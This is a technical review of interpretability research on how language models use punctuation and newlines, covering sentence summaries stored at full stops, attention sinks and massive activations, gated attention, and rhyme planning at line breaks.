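In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) recovered whole sentences from a language model's state at the full stop alone. They studied seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. For each model and layer they examined, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to read that state and write out the preceding text. They counted an output as correct only if every word was right.

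| Text before the full stop | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|
| Simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet" | 100% in every model and layer |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Typically above 85% |
| Longer sentences with varied grammar | Typically above 50% |

The simple sentences combined 80 job titles with 16 verbs, which allows about 100,000 sentences, so the decoder could not have succeeded by guessing. The result held even after the first layer. One round of attention is enough to copy a few words into the full stop, so these copies could be a by-product of how attention mixes tokens rather than a summary the model learned to make.

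The full stop's state also seems to hold mainly the words in order, so it is less like a summary than the term suggests. McCoy and colleagues tried to reproduce this state from a formula that pairs each word with its place in the sentence. Defining that place by counting from both ends of the sentence worked much better than defining it by grammatical role.

They could also replace a noun in this record by subtracting the vector for the old noun in its position and adding the vector for the new noun in the same position. The decoder then wrote the altered sentence nearly as reliably as it had written the originals. But the decoder is a separate network, so this doesn't show what the language model itself reads from the full stop.

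A further experiment by McCoy and colleagues gives evidence about which stored information a model uses. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, carried out tasks such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, while they edited its internal states to change the input. They compared editing every state that should contain the altered word, including those at later tokens, with editing only the states at the word itself. When the edit replaced one word with another, the narrower edit worked almost as well, although later tokens still held traces of the old word. The model must therefore have read the word mostly from the word's own position. When the edit moved a word to a different role in the sentence, the narrower edit worked much less well, so information about structure was spread over several tokens.

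These tasks require the model to repeat words exactly, so attending to the original words helps. A sentiment task requires only the overall sentiment, which a single token can carry more easily.

### Deleting punctuation from the prompt

If models rely on these tokens, deleting them should hurt. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k hides simple facts among up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Averaged over the four models, accuracy changed as follows:

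| Deleted from the text | MMLU (points) | BABILong-4k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | −1.1 | −3.9 |
| Articles | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Stopwords | −5.3 | −5.8 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | −6.2 | −7.1 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | −2.4 | −4.5 |

The models scored 40.3% on MMLU and 38.7% on BABILong-4k with the full text. Removing only the punctuation made little difference on MMLU and a moderate difference on the longer texts, which fits the finding that reliance on full stops grows with distance. Determiners were among the tokens from which a decoder could recover the most context, yet deleting "a", "an" and "the" did little harm, and Llama-3-8B did no worse without them on BABILong-4k. The amount of text a decoder can recover from a token is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's accuracy depends on that token.

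Deletion also makes the text unnatural and can change its meaning, so these losses may not come from removing tokens where the model stores information. Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to delete stopwords and punctuation only where this left the meaning intact, and accuracy still fell. But the instructions also said that if deleting all of them would alter the meaning, GPT-4o should remove the least important ones, so some meaning may still have been lost.

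The GPT-4o condition does not rule out the objection that the text is unnatural, since a sentence is still odd without its harmless commas. Two of its results suggest that this oddness matters. Mistral-7B scored 31.2% on BABILong-4k after the selective deletion and 31.4% when all stopwords and punctuation were deleted. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 30.8% and 32.2%. If the harm came from lost storage, deleting fewer tokens should have done less harm. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they do not support the storage account.

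None of the five conditions controls for the effect of unnatural text, for example by deleting an equal number of content words. Bai and colleagues' masking test avoids this problem, and hiding stopwords and punctuation in that test lowered performance by only 2.5 points. But the test blocked only the route from the demonstrations to the test example, so the punctuation marks could still have passed information to other tokens first.

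### Zeroing and swapping full stops

Reasoning problems made of short sentences allow a more precise test. In the RuleTaker dataset, a model reads facts and rules and then answers a question with "True", "False" or "Unknown". One example is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on this task gathers information about facts and rules at the full stops. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2B.

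They ran two tests in each layer. To test whether punctuation was necessary, they set only the states at the full stops and the question mark to zero. To test whether it was sufficient, they kept those states and set all the others to zero. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12 layers) | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 |
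| DeepSeek (24 layers) | First and last | First |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result is mostly about the question mark, so it is weaker evidence for full stops than it looks. Chauhan and colleagues tested the two separately in GPT-2 and found that in the last five layers the question mark was necessary and sufficient by itself. The question comes at the end of the prompt, so the question mark is probably the last token and the position where the model gives its answer. They don't state which position they read the answer from. If it was the question mark, the late-layer result is unsurprising, because by then the final position holds most of the information needed for the answer, and zeroing it would delete the answer whatever the final token was.

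No account easily explains DeepSeek's results. If a model's answer comes from one position, only that position matters after the last layer, so punctuation there should be either both necessary and sufficient or neither. In DeepSeek's last layer, it was sufficient but not necessary. Perhaps the study read the models' answers at different positions or used a strict threshold for calling a token necessary. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient only in the first layer, where it had had just one chance to collect information from earlier text.

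The evidence about full stops comes from GPT-2's first five layers, where they were necessary but not sufficient. This result is still open to the usual objection to zeroing. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well with only the question mark intact but badly with everything intact except the full stops. As Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other tokens, accuracy fell. They suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark, but the mixture of real and zeroed states is at least as likely to have disrupted the model.

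Swapping avoids zeros by using states from a real prompt. One of their examples uses these two prompts:

```
Base:      Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. If someone is happy, they are cool.
Override:  Ben is purple. Adam is cool. All happy are sad.
```

1. Run the override prompt and save the state at the first full stop, after "Ben is purple", in layer 4.
2. Run the base prompt with the question "Is Ben purple?" and put the saved state at its first full stop, after "Dave is nice".
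3. Check whether the answer is now "True".

Without the swap, the answer should be "Unknown", because the base prompt does not mention Ben. The prompt still reads "Dave is nice" after the swap, so an answer of "True" means that the full stop carried both the name and the colour. Some of the study's questions were about the base prompt instead, such as whether Dave is nice. These are weaker evidence, because the expected answer after the swap is "Unknown", which a model might also give if the swap had merely damaged its state.

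In GPT-2, the share of answers that followed the swapped full stop was highest in layer 4. In DeepSeek, it stayed just above 20% until layer 4, where it jumped to about 60%, and then fell back to 20%. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. Swapping the words of the first sentence without its full stop worked well in the earliest layers and much less well later, with a sharp drop at the layer where the full stop's influence peaked in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. This pattern would be expected if the sentence's content moved from the words to the full stop in the first few layers. The later fall in the full stop's influence would then mean that other tokens had already received that content.

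DeepSeek's peak can be consistent with the zeroing tests, in which punctuation was neither necessary nor sufficient in layer 4, because a full stop can hold a copy of a sentence that the model can also read elsewhere. Zeroing the copy then does little harm. A swap can still reveal the copy, because the fact about Ben exists nowhere else in the base prompt.

All three models had extra training on RuleTaker, which raised their accuracy from 27% for GPT-2, 44% for DeepSeek and 45% for Gemma to between 93% and 96%. The training text consisted of short sentences, each followed by a full stop, so it may have created or strengthened the models' tendency to store summaries at punctuation. Tigges and colleagues found summaries in models without such training, so the tendency does not depend on it, but the training may explain how strong the tendency is in GPT-2.

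The extra training also differed between models. Chauhan and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained DeepSeek and Gemma with LoRA, which adds small matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. GPT-2 may therefore depend more on punctuation because the training changed it more. They instead suggest that models with short context windows have more need to compress text early. This fits poorly with the windows they list, which are about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. DeepSeek's full stops mattered more than Gemma's, even though its window is longer. Chauhan and colleagues also mention that Gemma learned from a larger model's outputs, which might explain the difference.

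### Features that fire at sentence boundaries

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for boundary information without choosing a subject such as sentiment in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually name it after the tokens where it is active.

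*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reports two features in SmolLM2, a small open model, that respond to the marks themselves. One fires on full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and the other fires on a wider range of boundary markers. A language model wrote these descriptions from the 16 passages that activated each feature most. The features show that SmolLM2 registers the end of a sentence, but a feature that fires at every full stop cannot by itself indicate what the sentence was about.

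Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to stored content. They gave each feature j a learned number λ between 0 and 1 that sets how long its activation a lasts:

```
hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)
```

A feature that stops firing keeps 35% of its value after ten tokens when λ is 0.9, but only 1% after two tokens when λ is 0.1. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, fast features fired more often than expected at nouns, and slow features did so at punctuation and conjunctions. The slow features also tracked the subject of the text. A classifier that used only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one that used features chosen using subject labels.

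Luo and colleagues warn that we cannot tell what a feature encodes from where it fires, so firing at punctuation marks is not enough to conclude that the model updates a record of the topic there. The autoencoder also carries each feature forward by its own formula, so some of the memory comes from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

The change at a boundary may also begin before the full stop. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) tracked the states of Qwen3-4B as it processed stories. Neighbouring states varied in the most independent directions at the last word of a sentence, and the change from one token to the next was largest just after that word. These are correlations, but they agree with *The Geometry of Truth*, which found that the last word and the full stop both encoded whether a statement was true.

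### Differences between models

Transformers in general seem to carry earlier text in their representations of full stops. McCoy and colleagues found this in all seven models they tested, which come from different developers and include GPT-2-XL from 2019 as well as much newer systems. Any causal transformer can copy words forward, so a model without this property would be more surprising.

Models vary much more in how they use the text stored at punctuation than in whether they store it. Interventions have changed the answers of GPT-2, Pythia, DeepSeek and LLaMA models, but Gemma 2B hardly responded when Chauhan and colleagues swapped its first full stop. Gemma-3-27b, a later and larger model from the same family, stores enough at its full stops for a decoder to rebuild simple sentences perfectly. Nobody has run both tests on the same Gemma model, so the small one may store less. More likely,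 Gemma stores the text at full stops but usually reads it from somewhere else. Size may also matter within a family, as *The Geometry of Truth* reports that summarisation at punctuation depended more on context in the largest LLaMA model.

Researchers also disagree about what will happen as models handle longer texts. Tigges and colleagues expect summaries to become more important, because Pythia relied on full stops more when the relevant phrase was further back. Chauhan and colleagues expect models with long context windows to spread information over more tokens. The first prediction has better support because it comes from varying the distance within one model, while the second comes from comparing three models that also differ in size, design and training. But the distance experiment added at most 22 tokens, and even small models now accept thousands.

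## Why delimiters attract so much attention

Full stops may also attract attention for a reason unrelated to the information they store. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any weight that isn't useful elsewhere may go to delimiters.

### Losing the first token

The clearest evidence of surplus attention concerns the first token of a text. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues developed StreamingLLM, a method for generating very long texts with a small KV cache. The simplest way to keep the cache small is a sliding window, which holds only the most recent tokens. As Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) explain in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the window works until the first few tokens drop out of it. Perplexity then rises by orders of magnitude. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as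 uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Keeping the first four tokens in the cache alongside the recent ones brings perplexity back to normal.

Without those four tokens, the model had nowhere to put its surplus attention. Their content is usually trivial, so losing it can hardly have mattered. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector is almost zero, and 0.1 on the rest of the text. The head then adds very little to the residual stream. If the first token is removed, softmax scales the other weights up until they sum to 1, and the head's output becomes about ten times as large. If this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive states unlike any they received in training.

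Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the output of a head with a sink s as:

```
oᵢ ≈ (1 − aᵢₛ) × (weighted average of the other tokens' values)
```

The weight on the sink therefore controls how strong the head's output is. In several models, Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero, and that setting it to exactly zero barely reduced performance. Qiu and colleagues, as cited by Rizwan and colleagues, found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

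### From the first token to the full stop

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the first token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models, and how a delimiter can become one in the same way. Their explanation relies on massive activations, hidden-state coordinates that are far larger than the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. These occur only in the middle layers, in a few coordinates of a few tokens.

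1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1, whatever its query and key are. Each head just multiplies the token's state by fixed matrices, and attention becomes a linear map that is the same for every prompt.
2. This map turns the token's state towards one particular direction s, the trigger direction.
3. An early feed-forward block strongly amplifies states that point along s, which creates the massive activations.
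4. The residual stream carries them through the middle layers, until a block near the end adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.
5. Before each attention block, the model normalises every state, rescaling it to a standard length. A few huge coordinates make up nearly all of the first token's length, so its other coordinates shrink to almost nothing and its key is nearly the same in every text.
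6. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this constant key better than they match the keys of other ordinary tokens, so most of the weight goes to the first token.

The amplification in step 3 is so selective because it is quadratic. For an affected coordinate k and a normalised state h, the block's output is roughly:

```
outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)²
```

If a state's component along s becomes ten times as large, the output becomes a hundred times as large. The factor λₖ is large for only a few coordinates, and these share almost the same trigger direction, so they all become huge together. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the feed-forward half of the second layer.

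Normalisation then removes most of the differences between such tokens. For example, the states (3000, 2, 1) and (3000, −1, 4) become about (1.73, 0.001, 0.001) and (1.73, −0.001, 0.002), so a head receives nearly the same input from both.

Sun and colleagues tried nearly every vocabulary item as the first token of the input to seven models, and at least 98% of the items developed massive activations there. The same items rarely did so later in a text, so the position causes these activations, not the word.

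A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so step 1 should not apply. But Sun and colleagues argue that full stops and newlines act like the first token by attending mostly to themselves. The embeddings of these tokens align with the learned scaling weights in the normalisation step, which makes their vectors unusually long. A token's score with itself depends on its own vector twice, through the query and through the key, so doubling the vector's length quadruples that score but only doubles its scores with other tokens. If its score with itself is positive, the token attends mainly to itself whatever the context, and the remaining steps follow.

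This part of the argument has less support than the rest. The main text has numbers for first tokens but describes delimiters only in words, and it does not include a measurement of how much of a typical full stop's attention goes to itself.

A full stop that followed these steps completely would also be a bad place to store a summary. It would collect little text in the early layers, and in the middle layers its key and value in every head would be almost the same whatever sentence came before. Yet McCoy and colleagues recovered whole sentences from full stops in all seven of their models. Both findings can be right. The token attends to itself in several heads, but not necessarily all, so a remaining head could copy a few words. Massive activations also affect only a few tokens in a text, so most full stops may not have them. And normalisation shrinks the stored text without deleting it,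 so a separately trained decoder might recover text that the model's own heads can hardly use.

### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations are only one way to make a sink. Sun and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changed one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in this table is roughly the share of heads that give the first token a large weight.

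| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| 512 small heads instead of 32 large ones | 11.0% | 1,205 | 10.7 |
| Training only on predictions with over 1,000 tokens of context | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

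Two of these changes nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks in place. The last one made the activations ten times as large and led to far fewer sinks. Small heads probably have fewer sinks because their keys have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text by letting them put little weight on distant tokens that don't help predict the next word. Another possible explanation is that a head with a thousand tokens available can spread its weight thinly over all of them. Their values may then largely cancel out, so the head would add very little even without a special token.

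Rizwan and colleagues also found that attention to the first token depends on the training task. They trained very small models, with about a million parameters, to look up a value in a long sequence. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the models also had to predict the next token at every position, and 4.9% when they had to predict only the final answer. Both kinds of model retrieved the answer about equally often. The 31.6% is an average of three runs that ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, all higher than any of the three runs trained only on the final answer. This fits the idea of surplus attention, since a model that must produce an output at every position will often have heads with nothing useful to contribute.

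### Other routes to a sink

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's state looks ordinary until layer 7, where the normalisation step enlarges it much more than it enlarges other tokens and the feed-forward network amplifies the result. Attention sinks appear in the next layer. This largely agrees with Sun and colleagues, who found one or two early blocks responsible and place the jump at about the same depth in Qwen3 8B. The main difference is that Shi and colleagues attribute part of the jump to the normalisation weights. They focus on the first token throughout, so they explain the amplification well but say little about how a full stop could trigger it.

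GPT-2 instead produces its sink using a learned constant in its queries, the query bias b, which adds b·kⱼ to the score for token j. This term is the same for every attending token, so a key that points in a similar direction to b attracts attention from all of them. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) show in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first position has such a key. GPT-2 marks each position by adding a learned vector, the positional embedding, to the embedding of the token there. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the positional embedding for position 1 into a vector with a few very large coordinates, and the key matrices map these onto the direction of b.

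They tested this on 300 passages of 40 tokens by disabling one part at a time. The table gives the average weight that tokens in the second half of a passage put on the first position.

| Intervention | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the positional embedding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
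| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the huge coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The controls make this a convincing account of GPT-2, since neither the choice of first word nor zeroing random columns has any effect. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of the circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks, so the circuit can't explain sinks in general.

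This difference affects whether a delimiter can become a sink. Llama models do not add a positional embedding to each token, and Sun and colleagues trace the sinks in these models to a token that attends only to itself. A full stop can behave like such a token. In GPT-2, a full stop in the middle of a prompt cannot have the embedding of position 1, so the GPT-2 circuit alone would not turn it into a sink.

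Punctuation can also attract attention without resembling the first token. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a translation model, punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to their frequency in the training data, regardless of their position.

### Doing nothing or storing something

This explains how a token becomes a sink, but researchers still disagree about what sinks do for the model. One view is that a sink serves as a no-op, because a head with nothing to contribute can put its weight on a token with a tiny value vector. The other is that a sink stores information that many later tokens retrieve. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites work for each view, including an argument that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. The first token cannot attend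 to later text, so anything it supplies must be the same for every text that starts with that token, whereas a full stop can supply information about the text before it.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how to tell the two apart. They call the storage case broadcast, because the sink sends the same vector to many tokens. Their test starts from the length of the sink's value vector. Suppose a sink receives a weight of at least 1 − ε from each token, the head's output is never longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then the sink's value vector must satisfy:

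```
‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)
```

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and V = 5, the limit is 0.67. So if a head attends almost entirely to one token and its output is still close to zero, that token must have a short value vector. In the broadcast case, the value vector has an ordinary length, and the head's outputs at different tokens are all multiples of it.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Setting these vectors to zero made little difference, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors disrupted the model. In deeper layers, the sinks had value vectors of normal length, and removing their contribution harmed the model.

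One detail complicates the storage view. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with that of another sink, they did much less damage than when they used an ordinary token's value. Much of what these sinks send may therefore be generic. A sink could add a constant vector that the model depends on, without passing on anything about the input. For delimiters, this means that the length of the value vector isn't enough, and the test needs a swap as well:

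| What the full stop does | Length of its value | Setting the value to zero | Using the value from a full stop after a different sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs surplus attention | Near zero | Little effect | Little effect |
| Adds a constant | Ordinary | Changes the output | Little effect |
| Passes on a summary | Ordinary | Changes the output | Shifts the answer towards the other sentence |

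The first token in a language model's input mostly fits the first row, judging by what Fu and colleagues found when they zeroed its value. The fit may not be perfect, since Gao and Gao found that erasing the sink's value made predictions worse. For commas and full stops, Tigges and colleagues got results like the last row from their swaps in Pythia, as did Chauhan and colleagues in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. But a mark can pass on a summary without being a sink, so those swaps do not show what the most heavily attended marks do.

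Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks can become local sinks but often also gather context from the tokens before them, so they aren't always pure dumps for attention. They take this from earlier work on separators and did not measure it themselves. The first token is a more reliable dump. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying true dumps by a high attention weight together with a short value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues' figures for BERT are close to that test, and in them the separator token looked much more like a dump than commas and full stops did.

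### Gates that give punctuation a high score

Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, offer a different kind of evidence against the surplus view. They added a gate to each attention and feed-forward block of several Llama and Gemma models. The gate multiplies the block's output by numbers between 0 and 1 before it enters the residual stream, and training rewards low values. At each layer, the model skips the computation for the tokens with the lowest average gate values.

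In a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, the gates gave high values to the start-of-text token and punctuation, so these tokens should rarely skip a layer. Laitenberger and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the surplus view, because the gates should give low values to tokens that contain nothing important.

The evidence for punctuation is a plot of one short arithmetic problem, and the paper doesn't report how often punctuation marks skipped a layer. Across three test sets, the start token had the highest average gate value of any token, about 0.01 above the next. That gap is small, but it can matter when the method ranks tokens against each other.

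A more basic problem with the argument is that a gate controls what a block writes at a token's own position, not what other tokens read from there. If Sun and colleagues are right, a sink needs some of those writes, because a feed-forward block has to create the massive activation. A token that only absorbs attention could therefore still need a high gate value in some layers.

### Models with a built-in way to do nothing

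If sinks exist because a head cannot reduce its total attention, a model whose heads can reduce it should not need sinks. Developers have tried two ways of building such a model.

One is a learned sink parameter, an extra number s for each head that takes part in the softmax but has no token and no value vector:

```
aᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₘ exp(xᵢₘ))
```

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of token j. With s = 0, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights that add up to 0.92, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 give weights that add up to about 0.0005. A head can now output almost nothing by giving every token a low score.

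The other method is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's state. If the number is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

| Model | Method | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Sink parameter | No sink, according to Fu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Sink parameter | Still substantial, according to Fu and colleagues |
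| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Gate | No sink in the gated models that Fu and colleagues examined |
| Kimi K3 | Gate, in the 24 of its 93 layers that attend over the whole text | No published figures, according to Rizwan and colleagues |

Sink parameters have had mixed results. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial of a GPT-OSS-style sink parameter that absorbed much of the surplus attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left the parameter out of their final design, partly because it added complexity.

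Gates work better, at least in large models. Rizwan and colleagues report that in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a gate for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%. In Sun and colleagues' models, a gate for each head lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4%, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Gates with fixed values, which ignore the current token, left the sink ratio above 40%. This suggests that sinks let a head adjust its output from one token to the next, which a fixed gate can't do. Adding a gate had no clear effect in Rizwan and colleagues' very small models, but the gates were still mostly open after the brief training.

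Fu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters and found that removing the sinks did not lower their average score on ten benchmarks. The ordinary model scored 45.5%, the one with a sink parameter 46.4% and the gated one 46.3%. This supports the no-op view of the first token, since the models performed no worse when attention had another way to contribute nothing. It does not prove that view, because a model trained with a gate from the start could learn to keep any useful constant elsewhere.

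None of these figures covers delimiters, so it is unclear whether full stops and newlines still act as sinks in GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 or the gated Qwen models. A low figure for the first token doesn't rule this out. Rizwan and colleagues warn that a model whose sink sits on another token would score low on this measure while behaving exactly like a model with a sink. Fu and colleagues add that other tokens may absorb surplus attention even in a gated model, but leave the question to future work.

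The nearest evidence comes from image models. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to these models, the no-op sinks disappeared but the broadcast sinks increased. If language models behave the same way, gating should reduce attention to delimiters that only absorb surplus attention and leave it high for those that pass on a summary. Comparing the attention that full stops receive in otherwise identical models with and without gates would test this fairly directly.

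## Newlines and the planning of the next line

A newline comes between a finished line and one the model has yet to write, so it might hold information about either. Its state depends only on earlier text, so any information it holds about the next line must be a prediction. Rhyming verse is convenient for studying such predictions because the last word of one line limits how the next can end.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

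The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it arrived at "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the model's feed-forward blocks using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline after the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

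Lindsey and colleagues then steered the model by strengthening or weakening chosen features while it ran. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing "rabbit" produced the line "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" at one token at a time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that this intervention had an effect only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

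Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because both the model and the transcoder are private. Maar and colleagues point out that the study did not analyse the model's states at the last word of the first line, and those states could hold the same information.

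*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling an internal state a plan. The state must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later on (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word or idea (backward planning). The carrot couplet meets both conditions. After reading "The capital of Texas", by contrast, a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be only forward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

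### What probes find at the newline

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the upcoming rhyme in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first lines of 1,200 couplets and had it write the second lines. They trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at a single position, and tested the probes on the other 200.

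Probes at the newline and at the last word of the first line did much better than probes at tokens within the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the token after it. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B.

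Ma and Rui also tried probes on ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, about the average distance from the newline to the rhyme, these probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This control is weaker than it looks, because the rhyme depends on the word just before the newline. If the first line ends in "fright" and the newline position has merely copied that word, a probe can learn to predict "night". They acknowledge this possibility.

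### Steering small models

Jacopin repeated the Anthropic steering experiment on seven combinations of four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six public transcoders. He first counted the active features that promote words with the upcoming rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, they made up 0.00% of active features at newlines and 0.28% at mid-line control tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. The newline rate was higher in three of the Qwen3 combinations, but the largest difference was 0.76% versus 0.69%.

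He then injected a feature for a different rhyming word at each token of a prompt that stopped just before the rhyme. In six combinations, this worked only at the final token, and in the seventh only at the token before it. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but stayed below 0.01 in every Qwen3 combination.

This pattern doesn't require a plan. The model predicts the next word from the final token, so a feature that promotes "around" can directly raise that word's probability when active at that token. Random features also had their greatest effect at that position, on whatever words they promoted.

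A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended prompts at the newline and let the models write the whole line. When he injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B at the newline, 703 of 720 lines began with that word. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about." The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose only from 21 to 38, and some of those repeated "around". Among lines without "around", that number fell from 17 to 0. The injection strongly affected the next word but did not redirect the rhyme about six words later.

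In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma model, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched for features that both represented a later word and influenced the words leading to it, and found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

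### Information that the model doesn't use

These results do not contradict Ma and Rui's. Jacopin's models fall in the size range where the newline had little or no advantage in Qwen3 and Llama-3, which explains part of the difference. Probing a state and exchanging it with another also measure different things. Suppose the state at the newline is (3, 4) after a line ending in "fright" and (3, −4) after one ending in "pain". A probe that reads the second number will identify the rhyme every time. But if later heads take the rhyme from the last word, or read only the first number, exchanging the two states will not change the next line.

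Ma and Rui tested for this with activation patching. They used five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched one position in every layer at once, and the table shows how often the second line then took the other prompt's rhyme. Each figure is based on 100 samples.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
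| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe could find the rhyme at the newline, but changing the newline had almost no effect. These models used the last word instead. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five pairs, but the difference between Gemma-3 27B and the others is far too large to be noise.

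Jacopin did a similar test on Gemma 2 2B, with pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. He replaced the newline's state in every layer with its state from the other poem and let the model write the fourth line. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be chance. The newline's states in the two poems differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so they contained some information about the last word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

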